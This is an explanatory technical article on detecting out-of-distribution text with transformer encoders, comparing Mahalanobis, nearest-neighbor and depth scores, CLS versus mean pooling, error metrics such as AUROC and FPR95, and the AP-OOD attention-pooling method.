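# Choosing layers, pooling tokens and combining scores to detect unfamiliar text with transformers

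## How a text becomes a distance score

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input resembles the data a machine-learning model learned from. For text, in-distribution means the kind of text the detector was fitted on, and OOD means text from a different source, topic, style or task. The detector gives each new text a score and classifies the text as unfamiliar if the score is beyond a threshold.

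Such a detector is usually needed because a text classifier can only choose from a fixed list of answers. A chatbot might sort requests into 150 intents, which are the things users want done. It assigns one of the 150 even to a request that fits none of them, and the probability it gives that intent is not reliably low. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, cite earlier studies in which OOD inputs often got high class probabilities. They propose that a system reject such inputs or pass them to a model built for them. A chatbot can ask a clarifying question or answer "I don't know", as Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) describe in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. In a document-processing system, a person can handle the unusual cases, as Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023)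 suggest in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*.

Baran and colleagues separate semantic shift, where the text belongs to a class absent from the training data, from background shift, where the classes stay the same but the source or writing style changes. A film review in an unusual style is still positive or negative, and a sentiment classifier may well label it correctly. Zhou and colleagues therefore reserve the term OOD mainly for semantic shift. The wider definition used here covers both, so a good detector will sometimes flag texts that the classifier could have labelled correctly.

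### One sentence, 120 vectors

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of hidden layers. Each layer produces a new vector for each token, mixing in information from other tokens. In an encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, every token can draw on the whole text, while in a decoder, such as GPT, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

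Much of the research on text uses RoBERTa-base, an encoder with 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector. If the tokenizer splits none of the words in the request "Why did my card stop working yesterday?", it produces eight tokens, including the question mark. The model adds a special token at each end, making ten. Twelve layers times ten tokens gives 120 vectors, or 92,160 numbers. A text of $n$ tokens gives $12n$ vectors. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write $h_i^j$ for the vector of token $j$ at layer $i$, and use $i=0$ for the starting vectors, which carry no context. The detector has to reduce all these vectors to a single number.

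The input begins with the CLS token (short for "classification"), and the classifier uses this token's last-layer vector, one of the 120. The network is trained in two stages. During pretraining, it learns general patterns of language from a very large body of text, over 160 gigabytes for RoBERTa. During fine-tuning, engineers continue training it on a much smaller labelled set, such as 15,000 requests sorted into 150 intents, until the classifier can use the last-layer CLS vector to distinguish the intents.

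Pooling reduces a layer's many token vectors to one vector. One can take the CLS vector or average all the token vectors (mean pooling). Suppose for now that we have chosen a method and each text is one vector $z$ of 768 numbers. The next step is to measure how far $z$ lies from the training data.

### Distance in units of spread

The obvious measure is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance from $z$ to the average training vector. This distance treats every direction alike, but the training data may vary widely along one direction and hardly at all along another. A deviation that is routine along the first would then be very unusual along the second.

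The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each deviation against the spread of the training data in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into an OOD score for image classifiers. They compute a mean vector $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how the coordinates vary and vary together, which all the classes share:

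$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $N_c$ the number in class $c$, and $y_i$ the label of example $i$. The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class:

$$s_M(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

The minimum is there because a familiar text need only resemble one class. A request about a lost card lies far from the intent for booking flights, and nobody should hold that against it. (Some papers put a minus sign in front and speak of a confidence score, so that high means familiar. The ranking of texts is the same.)

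For example, suppose two-dimensional data have their mean at the origin and covariance $\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.25)$, so the standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The points $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4=1$ and $2^2/0.25=16$. The first point is an unremarkable one standard deviation from the mean, while the second is four standard deviations away.

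Lee and colleagues gave a reason to expect this to work. If the vectors of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all classes share one covariance, the score is, up to constants, the negative log of the probability density under the nearest class. Such Gaussians also give class probabilities with exactly the form of a softmax classifier, the standard last step of a neural classifier. From this they argued that vectors from a softmax classifier might be roughly Gaussian. This does not prove that they are, since a softmax classifier can also be accurate on vectors that are far from Gaussian. *Mahalanobis++*, a 2025 paper on image models, reports a case where the assumption fails badly. It traces the score's uneven performance across models to large differences in the lengths of the vectors, and finds that scaling every vector to length one largely fixes the problem.

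The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) stresses that the shared covariance is the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size, not the covariance of the whole dataset. The latter would also count the gaps between the class means as spread, making the data look wider than any class is.

Each class can also have its own covariance $\Sigma_c$, with the minimum taken over classes as before. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) writes the score this way. Separate covariances fit better if the classes differ in shape, but they need far more data. A symmetric matrix with 768 rows has 295,296 distinct entries. If a class has only 100 training requests, its covariance has rank 99 at most, so hundreds of directions have no measured spread and the matrix has no inverse. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*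 (2022) gives this shortage of examples as the reason for sharing one covariance across classes.

Sharing does not help when the whole training set is small. Talur and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on five examples per class of ROSTD, a set of requests to a digital assistant, and measured the result by AUROC. This is the chance that a random OOD text scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the covariance computed from 60 vectors, Talur and colleagues got 0.850. They then kept the training regime of five examples per class but computed the covariance from about 30,000 vectors, and the AUROC rose to 0.989. So the encoder had already learned to separate the texts, and most of the loss came from a bad estimate of the spread. In practice the 30,000 examples do not exist. A cheap substitute is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated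 matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrink}}=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances and $d$ is 768, so shrinkage gives every direction at least a small fraction of the average variance. With $\alpha=0.1$, it raised the five-example result on ROSTD from 0.851 to 0.944. It made no useful difference with a larger sample of 1,500 vectors from the 150 intents of the CLINC150 dataset.

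### Neighbors and depth

A nearest-neighbor score drops the Gaussian assumption and compares the new text with individual training texts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), again a paper on images, scales all vectors to length one and takes the distance to the $k$-th closest training vector:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(z)=\lVert \hat z-\hat z_{(k)}\rVert,\qquad \hat z=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

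where $\hat z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest of the scaled training vectors. Zhou and colleagues use a close relative, the maximum-cosine score. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and the score is the negative of the highest similarity to any reference text $z_i$:

$$s_{\cos}(z)=-\max_i\,\frac{\langle z,z_i\rangle}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}$$

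For vectors $u$ and $v$ of length one, $\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$. With $k=1$ and the same reference texts, Euclidean distance and cosine distance therefore rank all inputs identically, so a paper's results for one effectively apply to the other.

For 15,000 training texts in 150 classes, a neighbor score stores about 11.5 million numbers per layer, while the class means and a shared covariance take about 0.7 million. The gain in accuracy from the extra storage depends on the data. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on four in-distribution datasets and measured an average AUROC of 0.985 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.982 for maximum cosine and 0.941 for the largest class probability, the standard baseline, which uses no distance. Baran and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on news headlines and found the neighbor score the best of eight methods, which did not include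 the Mahalanobis distance. The neighbor score reached 0.998 against film reviews but only 0.801 against headlines from news categories held out of training. In these results, the kind of unfamiliar text made a much larger difference than the choice between the Mahalanobis distance and maximum cosine.

Rank-weighted depth takes a third route. It asks how central a point is in a cloud, using only counts. Draw a random direction $u_k$, project the new vector and all the training vectors of a class onto it, and count what share of the training vectors falls on each side of the new one. Keep the smaller share. Then average over many directions:

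$$D(z)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\left\{\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}\mathbb{1}\big[\langle u_k,z_i-z\rangle\le 0\big],\;\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}\mathbb{1}\big[\langle u_k,z_i-z\rangle>0\big]\right\}$$

A point in the very middle has half the data on either side and a depth near 0.5, while a point outside the cloud in every direction has a depth of 0. Depth decreases as a point gets farther from the data, so a detector has to flip its sign to use it as a distance. Computing depth doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix.

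However, depth can miss an anomaly that lies along a narrow axis, as the two points from the earlier example show. For Gaussian data with covariance $\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.25)$, the depth of $(2,0)$ is about 0.20 and the depth of $(0,2)$ is about 0.19, whereas their Mahalanobis distances differed by a factor of 16. A random direction usually mixes the wide axis with the narrow one, and the scatter along the wide axis then hides the anomaly. With 768 axes, a random direction is even less likely to align with a particular narrow one. This may partly explain why depth did worse than the other scores in one comparison. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* tests them on about 180 pairs of datasets with BERT and RoBERTa models. On last-layer vectors, depth averaged an AUROC of 0.66, against 0.92 for both Mahalanobis distance and maximum cosine.

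### Reading the error rates

AUROC summarizes the ranking over all possible thresholds, but a working system needs a single threshold. It is usually set from the training data, because future OOD texts aren't available for tuning. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the neighbor distance for each of the $n$ reference points, sorts the distances, and puts the threshold at position $n(1-\alpha)$. With 10,000 texts and $\alpha=0.05$, that is the 9,500th distance, and the intended false-alarm rate is 5 percent. The real rate may be higher because fine-tuning has pulled the training texts into tight groups, and new texts of the same kind may not land as close.

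Papers usually add a second measure, FPR95, which is the false positive rate at the threshold that correctly classifies 95 percent of the positive class. Zhou et al. and Chen et al. call it FAR95. Its meaning depends on which class is treated as positive. If OOD text is positive, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution texts wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95 percent of OOD texts. If in-distribution text is positive, FPR95 is the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95 percent of in-distribution texts.

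FPR95 can differ greatly depending on which class is treated as positive. For the detector with the 60-vector covariance, Talur and colleagues report 38 percent with OOD text as positive and 75 percent with in-distribution text as positive, using the same model, data and scores. Lee and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues all treat in-distribution text as positive, while *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation* treats OOD text as positive. Baran and colleagues define the measure without saying which class they mean. FPR95 values from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even on the same dataset. AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

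Neither measure reflects how rare OOD text is. Suppose 100 texts in 10,000 are OOD and a detector has an FPR95 of 7 percent with OOD as the positive class. At the threshold where it catches 95 of the 100, it also flags 693 ordinary texts, about seven false alarms for every OOD text it catches.

### The last layer as the early default

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) brought the Mahalanobis score into common use for transformers with *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. They fine-tuned several networks on three sets of requests to digital assistants and compared ways to detect requests outside the known intents. With RoBERTa, the Mahalanobis distance beat the largest class probability on all three sets, raising AUROC from 0.971 to 0.984 on CLINC150, from 0.993 to 0.998 on ROSTD, and from 0.953 to 0.976 on SNIPS, where they held out some of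 the intents to serve as OOD text. In the abstract, they put the margin over other methods at 1 to 5 percent.

Podolskiy and colleagues tested Euclidean distance separately, and that margin does not refer to it. They report that every variant of the Mahalanobis distance beat it "by far", showing the results in a chart without giving numbers in the text. Lee and colleagues had already found that Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance on images. Xu, He and colleagues also tried both distances on user requests in *A Deep Generative Distance-Based Classifier for Out-of-Domain Detection with Mahalanobis Space*.

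The explanation that Podolskiy and colleagues offer is more useful than the ranking. They rewrote the distance along the principal components of the training data, which are the perpendicular directions of greatest to least spread:

$$s_M(z)=\min_c\sum_{i=1}^{768}\frac{y_i(z-\mu_c)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the deviation along component $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training data there. After fine-tuning on CLINC150, the 150 class means were nearly at right angles to one another and almost equal in length, and the in-distribution texts clustered tightly around them. Such data fill roughly 150 dimensions and leave the other 600 or so almost empty. OOD requests had noticeable deviations in those nearly empty directions, where $\lambda_i$ is so small that dividing by it makes even a small deviation add a lot to the distance. Euclidean distance skips the division and so misses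 most of the signal. The pattern did not appear in RoBERTa before fine-tuning or in a convolutional network, an older design. How well the formula works depends on the vectors it is given, and with the convolutional network on SNIPS, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.871, below the class probability's 0.937.

Even with good vectors, a detector can accept unfamiliar text that resembles a known intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" as familiar, although no intent covers it.

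Podolskiy and colleagues describe $\psi(x)$ only as "a vector representation of the utterance" and name neither the layer nor the pooling. Chen and colleagues describe the method as using the last-layer CLS vector, and *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation* lists it among the works that rely on the last layer. Zhou and colleagues, writing in the same year as Podolskiy and colleagues, explicitly chose the same vector. They call its source the "penultimate layer", by which they mean the input to the softmax. This default was convenient because the classifier computes the vector anyway, but fine-tuning shaped it to tell known classes apart, not to detect unknown ones.

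### What is left to choose

The default uses one of the 120 vectors in the example sentence. A detector can use the CLS vector, average the vectors of all the tokens, or weight them in some other way. It can do this at one layer or several, and there are 4,095 ways to choose one or more of 12 layers.

With more than one layer, we must also choose whether to combine the layers before or after measuring distance. Embedding merging combines the vectors of several layers into one vector and measures a single distance. Score aggregation measures a distance at each layer and then combines the 12 scores. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose two layers have the covariance of the earlier example, and a text deviates from the mean by $(0,2)$ at one layer and by $(0,-2)$ at the other. Each layer score is 16, but the average of the two vectors is exactly at the mean, so its distance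 is 0. If the deviations point the same way at both layers, averaging the vectors first can be better, because it partly cancels the ordinary scatter of the training texts but keeps the deviation.

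## Averaging all tokens or reading the CLS token

At the last layer of RoBERTa-base, the request about a card that stopped working has ten vectors. A detector can keep only the first of them, the CLS vector, or average all ten:

$$z_{\text{CLS}}=h_{12}^{1},\qquad z_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}h_{12}^{j}$$

In an encoder, the CLS vector and the mean of the token vectors both depend on the whole text, but they weight tokens differently. The network learns the weights behind the CLS vector, and fine-tuning adjusts them to suit the classifier. The mean gives each of the $n$ token vectors a weight of $1/n$, whether or not that token helps to tell the classes apart. CLS is more common for detection, but some researchers use the mean throughout, as in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble* (2022).

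### What fine-tuning removes

A film review classifier only has to decide whether a review is positive or negative. Fine-tuning pushes the CLS vectors of the two classes apart, and the classifier loses no accuracy if those vectors stop reflecting the text's length, word order or subject. These features often mark a text as unfamiliar.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how fine-tuning affects detection in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. They fitted a Mahalanobis detector on SST-2, a set of film reviews averaging 19 tokens, and tested it on IMDB, where the reviews average 230 tokens. With CLS vectors from RoBERTa-base, the detector wrongly accepted 0.01 percent of the IMDB reviews before the model was fine-tuned on SST-2 and 91 percent afterwards. They also used probes, small classifiers that predict one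 property of a text from its vector, to track the network during fine-tuning. The probes for sentence length and word order became less accurate over time, and the detector's AUROC fell with them.

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) report that before fine-tuning, texts from one source form a single cluster, well away from texts from other sources. Fine-tuning splits this cluster into one cluster per class, and unfamiliar texts end up in the gaps between them. With IMDB as the in-distribution data and SST-2 as OOD, fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.996 to 0.893. But when the unfamiliar texts were news items from held-out categories, it raised the AUROC from 0.550 to 0.877. So fine-tuning helps detect new classes from the same source but makes a new source or style harder to detect. Both studies used the CLS vector before and after fine-tuning,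 so the loss comes from fine-tuning and not from the CLS position.

The classifier doesn't use the other last-layer vectors, so fine-tuning changes them only indirectly, through the weights that all tokens share. Their average should therefore keep somewhat more general information than the CLS vector. Chen and colleagues (2022) found this with ten probes on RoBERTa-base models fine-tuned on SST-2. The mean beat the CLS vector on all ten, with an average accuracy of 59.8 percent against 56.3. The gap was largest for sentence length, at 61.7 percent against 48.6. Although every token contributes to the mean, the probe for recognizing which words a sentence contains reached only 12.2 percent accuracy with it, against 10.8 with the CLS vector.

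Averaging also discards how the token vectors spread around their mean, so two texts with quite different token vectors can have the same mean. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measure this risk for a pair of texts as $(1-d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma$, where $d_\mu$ is the distance between the two means and $d_\Sigma$ is the distance between the covariance matrices of the two sets of tokens, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The value is high when the means are close but the tokens spread differently. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, it averaged 0.396 for BERT without further training and 0.018 for GTE-base, an encoder built on BERT and trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. Seven of the eight encoders with such training had a lower value than the model they started from. Hara and colleagues did not test OOD detection, but their result suggests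 that the mean is a riskier summary in plain BERT than in encoders trained for comparing texts. *AP-OOD* (2026) cites the loss of token-level structure as its reason for replacing the plain average with attention pooling, which learns how to weight the tokens.

### The last-layer comparison

Chen and colleagues (2022) compared the two poolings on OOD detection. They fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa-base model on each of four datasets: SST-2 and IMDB (both film reviews), TREC-10 (questions sorted into six types), and 20 Newsgroups (posts from 20 online discussion groups). They trained each model for five epochs (passes through the data) and kept the version that classified a validation set best.

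The OOD texts for each model came from the other datasets, except that Chen and colleagues did not test the two sets of film reviews against each other. They added English sentences from two translation datasets, Multi30k and WMT16, and sentence pairs from two datasets about logical inference, RTE and SNLI. The score was the Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix. The fine-tuned models were the same for both poolings, so the choice of vector is the only difference. The results are averages over five random seeds:

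| In-distribution data | Average length in tokens | AUROC, CLS | AUROC, mean | FPR95, CLS | FPR95, mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | 19 | 0.9188 | 0.9314 | 48.82% | 41.24% |
| IMDB | 230 | 0.9919 | 0.9967 | 2.86% | 1.09% |
| TREC-10 | 10 | 0.9912 | 0.9829 | 2.25% | 2.88% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 289 | 0.9675 | 0.9707 | 15.75% | 14.07% |
| Average | | 0.9674 | 0.9704 | 17.42% | 14.82% |

Averaging the tokens lowers FPR95, here the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted, by 2.6 percentage points. Nearly three quarters of that improvement comes from SST-2. On the other three datasets, the average AUROC is 0.9835 for CLS and 0.9834 for the mean. On TREC-10, the mean is worse on both measures. Chen and colleagues don't report the spread across seeds, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

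Token averaging alone therefore improves detection slightly and unevenly. AUROC rose most on the two film-review datasets. This is consistent with the idea that the CLS vector keeps less of its general information when the task has only two classes, but four datasets are too few to establish it. Even with averaging, the SST-2 detector accepts 41 percent of the OOD texts.

### Encoders without fine-tuning

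If fine-tuning is what damages the CLS vector, the choice of pooling might be expected to matter less in an encoder that has had none. In fact it still matters, and in a different way. Chen and colleagues (2023) compared last-layer CLS and mean vectors from RoBERTa-base without fine-tuning, on eight pairs of in-distribution and OOD datasets. The mean lowered the average FPR95 from 50.3 to 46.3 percent, but this average combines two opposite changes:

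| Type of OOD text | FPR95, CLS | FPR95, mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same task, different source or style | 29.9% | 36.1% |
| Classes held out of training | 70.7% | 56.4% |

The mean was worse at detecting a change of source or style but much better at detecting new classes. This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that the mean always keeps more of a text's surface features. Fine-tuning still had a clear advantage on new classes, where the fine-tuned model's CLS vector had an FPR95 of 33.9 percent.

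*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compares the two more broadly, using BERT-large, again without fine-tuning. It builds 12 anomaly-detection tasks from classification datasets by treating some classes as normal and others as anomalous, and averages AUROC over ten detection methods. Across the 12 tasks, the average is 0.635 for CLS and 0.677 for mean pooling. Mean pooling scored higher on eight tasks, and CLS never led by more than 0.02.

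As with SST-2, much of the difference comes from one dataset. On Reuters news, the mean raised AUROC from 0.601 to 0.803, 40 percent of the total gain. On IMDB, where positive reviews were normal and negative ones anomalous, the two poolings scored 0.453 and 0.454, both worse than guessing. Changing the pooling cannot help if the vectors don't separate the texts. Xiao and Fan also tested larger decoder models, where the last token usually beat the mean.

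So the evidence from encoders without fine-tuning leans toward the mean, except perhaps when the expected OOD text differs mainly in source or style.

### Encoders trained for sentence similarity

A detector works by comparing distances between texts, so an encoder trained to make distance reflect meaning seems a natural choice. Chen and colleagues (2022) tested two well-known families, both built on RoBERTa-base. Sentence-BERT trains on pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other, and its default is the last-layer mean. SimCSE has a version trained on the same type of labelled data and an unsupervised version trained without labels, and its default is the last-layer CLS vector. Chen and colleagues used each encoder with its default pooling, both as supplied and after fine-tuning on the in-distribution classes. The average FPR95 over the same four datasets was:

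| Encoder and pooling | As supplied | After fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentence-BERT, mean | 11.52% | 13.40% |
| SimCSE, unsupervised, CLS | 28.55% | 17.25% |
| SimCSE, supervised, CLS | 17.75% | 13.99% |
| Ordinary RoBERTa-base, CLS | not tested | 17.42% |
| Ordinary RoBERTa-base, mean | not tested | 14.82% |

Embeddings trained for sentence similarity are not always better detectors. Sentence-BERT as supplied had the lowest error in this comparison, but unsupervised SimCSE had by far the highest. It did worst on TREC-10, where it accepted 62.7 percent of OOD texts, compared with 2.3 percent for the ordinary fine-tuned classifier. On 20 Newsgroups, however, it accepted none, while the ordinary classifier accepted 15.8 percent. One possible reason for the mixed results is that training for similarity encourages an encoder to ignore differences that don't affect meaning, some of which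 would have helped a detector.

Fine-tuning narrowed the differences between the three encoders but did not help in every case. For Sentence-BERT, it lowered FPR95 from 19.0 to 0.8 percent on TREC-10 but raised it from 21.0 to 35.0 percent on SST-2.

Sentence-BERT and SimCSE differ in training as well as pooling, so Sentence-BERT's lead doesn't show that averaging tokens works better than reading CLS. The test data may also contribute to the lead, because two of the OOD collections, RTE and SNLI, contain the same type of sentence pairs that Sentence-BERT and supervised SimCSE were trained on.

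### How text length affects the mean

An average over many tokens is steadier than an average over few, so the length of a text can change its score even if its content is ordinary. A simplified model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that each token vector is a fixed center plus random scatter with covariance $S$, independent from one token to the next. The mean of $n$ tokens then has covariance $S/n$. A detector fitted on texts of $n_0$ tokens learns the covariance $S/n_0$. If a new text has $n$ tokens and its center differs by $\delta$, its expected squared Mahalanobis distance is

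$$\mathbb{E}[s_M]=n_0\,\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta+\frac{n_0}{n}\,d$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, 768 for RoBERTa-base. The first term comes from the unfamiliar content. It grows with $n_0$, because long training texts have steadier averages, against which a given shift stands out more. The second term depends only on length and equals 768 for a text as long as the training texts.

If a detector is fitted on reviews of 230 tokens, like those in IMDB, an ordinary review of 19 tokens would have an expected squared distance of about 9,300, twelve times the normal value, and the detector would flag it. If the detector were instead fitted on reviews of 19 tokens, an ordinary review of 230 tokens would have an expected squared distance of about 63. It would look more typical than the training data, so a real shift in content would have to make up that difference before the detector flagged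 it.

Real encoders depart from this model. The tokens of a text share a subject and influence one another, so averaging does not reduce their scatter as much as the model predicts. In an exploratory test, Chen and colleagues (2022) fitted a detector on the short reviews of SST-2 and tested it against the long posts of 20 Newsgroups. The AUROC was 0.932 with the last-layer mean and 0.905 with CLS. If length acted only as the second term describes and nothing else differed, the long posts would have looked more familiar than the reviews, and the AUROC would have been below 0.5.

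Older word vectors give a word the same vector in every sentence. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) found that the average of these vectors gets shorter as the sentence gets longer. From the average alone, a classifier could place a sentence in one of eight length bands with 45 to 65 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for always choosing the most common band. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so most of the information about length came from the averaging rather than the words.

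The variety of a text's content matters too. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derive the length of an average of $k$ vectors that each have length one. If $C$ is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between pairs of them, then

$$\lVert\mu\rVert^2=1-C+\frac{C}{k}$$

Only the last term depends on the number of vectors, and it quickly becomes negligible as that number grows. With $C=0.5$, the squared length is 0.55 for 10 vectors and 0.5025 for 200. Gao and colleagues conclude from controlled experiments with sentence encoders that pooled vectors crowd together more because of changes of subject within a text than because of its length.

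*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) reports that mean-pooled vectors varied very little from text to text, attributes this to tokens that many texts share, and uses CLS vectors instead. This low variation does not necessarily hurt a detector, because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread of the training data, so shrinking all differences by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Averaging does harm only where it shrinks the gap between familiar and unfamiliar texts more than it shrinks the ordinary variation among familiar ones. Plotting the scores of held-out in-distribution texts against their length can show whether length is distorting the scores, and it requires no OOD data.

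## What an average hides, and pooling that is learned

Averaging can remove the difference between familiar and unfamiliar text. *AP-OOD* demonstrates this with artificial texts of two tokens, where each token is a vector of two numbers. In a familiar text, one token lies near $(1,1)$ and the other near $(-1,-1)$. In an unfamiliar text, one lies near $(-1,1)$ and the other near $(1,-1)$. Every token has Gaussian scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction.

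The four points are the corners of a square, and each kind of text occupies one diagonal. Both diagonals are centered at the origin, and the scatter of the mean is the same for both, so the two kinds of text have exactly the same distribution of mean vectors. No score computed from the mean, such as a Mahalanobis distance, a nearest-neighbor score or a depth, can do better than guessing, even with more training data. The individual tokens are easy to tell apart, since every unfamiliar token is about 2 units from the nearest familiar one.

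Real texts are unlikely to cancel this neatly in hundreds of dimensions. Experiments are needed to measure how much averaging harms detection in practice, and the AP-OOD method allows a fairly direct test because it includes the ordinary average as a special case.

### From the Mahalanobis distance to learned weights

A model that writes summaries or translations has no classes, so the usual Mahalanobis detector for such a model has one mean $\mu$ and one covariance $\Sigma$ for the whole training set. AP-OOD starts by splitting the inverse covariance into $D$ vectors, where $D$ is the number of dimensions, so that $\Sigma^{-1}=\sum_j w_jw_j^\top$. The distance of a text's mean vector $\bar z$ then becomes a sum of squared projections:

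$$d^2(\bar z,\mu)=\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left(w_j^\top\bar z-w_j^\top\mu\right)^2$$

The $w_j$ can be the principal components of the training data, each divided by the standard deviation along it. This gives the same sum that Podolskiy and colleagues used to explain why the Mahalanobis distance works.

Projecting the mean of the tokens gives the same number as averaging the projections of the tokens, $w_j^\top z_s$, with a weight of $1/n$ each. AP-OOD replaces these equal weights with a softmax, which gives more weight to tokens with larger projections:

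$$a_j(Z)=\sum_{s=1}^{n}p_{s}\,w_j^\top z_s,\qquad p_{s}=\frac{\exp(\beta\,w_j^\top z_s)}{\sum_{s'}\exp(\beta\,w_j^\top z_{s'})}$$

Here $Z$ stands for all the token vectors of the text. The constant $\beta$, called the inverse temperature, controls how unequal the weights are. At $\beta=0$ they are all equal, and as $\beta$ grows, $a_j$ approaches the largest single projection. The learned vector $w_j$ determines which tokens get the most weight and is also the direction along which the detector measures them. In transformer terms, $w_j$ is a query and each term of the sum is a head.

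The training data need the same treatment, because otherwise the detector would compare a weighted value with an unweighted one. AP-OOD joins the tokens of all training texts into one very long sequence $\tilde Z$ and applies the same softmax to it. With $M$ heads, the distance is

$$d^2(Z,\tilde Z)=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(a_j(Z)-a_j(\tilde Z)\right)^2$$

The joined sequence is too long to hold in memory, so training uses the tokens of the current batch in its place. The program computes the full value piece by piece at the end.

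In the square example, with one head, $w=(1,1)$, $\beta=1$ and the scatter ignored, a familiar text has projections of 2 and $-2$. These get weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so $a=1.93$. The joined training texts contain the same mixture of tokens, so they also have $a=1.93$, and the familiar text's distance from them is 0. In an unfamiliar text both projections are 0, so $a=0$ and the squared distance is $1.93^2\approx3.7$. Setting $\beta=0$ makes $a=0$ for both kinds of text, so they are again indistinguishable.

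With $\beta=0$ and as many heads as dimensions, the formula reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on mean-pooled vectors, provided the $w_j$ make up $\Sigma^{-1}$. The proof in *AP-OOD* assumes that all texts have the same length. Otherwise, long texts would count for more in the joined sequence than in an average over texts.

### Why the loss needs a logarithm

Training uses only familiar texts and leaves the transformer unchanged. It minimizes

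$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}d^2(Z_i,\tilde Z)-\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log\lVert w_j\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the distances of familiar texts small. On its own, it could be minimized by shrinking every $w_j$ to zero, but this would be useless because every text, familiar or not, would be at distance 0. The second term prevents this because $-\log\lVert w_j\rVert^2$ increases without limit as $w_j$ approaches zero.

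For $\beta=0$, let $w=ru$, where $u$ is a unit vector, and let $v$ be the variance of the training means along $u$. The head's share of the loss is then $r^2v-\log r^2$, which is smallest at $r^2=1/v$. So the logarithm makes the head divide by the standard deviation, as the Mahalanobis distance does.

The loss at that point is $1+\log v$, so a head's loss is lowest in the direction where the training texts vary least. Nothing in the loss pushes the heads towards different directions. With $\beta=0$ they would all tend towards the same one, and the trained detector would not reproduce the Mahalanobis distance even though its formula can express it. With a positive $\beta$ the loss can have several local minima (the square has one at each of the two familiar points), and heads that start in different places can end up in different minima. *AP-OOD* describes extra heads as a way of finding more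 minima, and in its experiments the heads learned largely independently of one another.

A head can also have several queries. The softmax then runs over every token-query pair, and $a_j$ is the weighted sum of all their projections. If the number of heads times the number of queries per head equals $D$, the method learns $D^2$ numbers, as many as the covariance matrix has entries.

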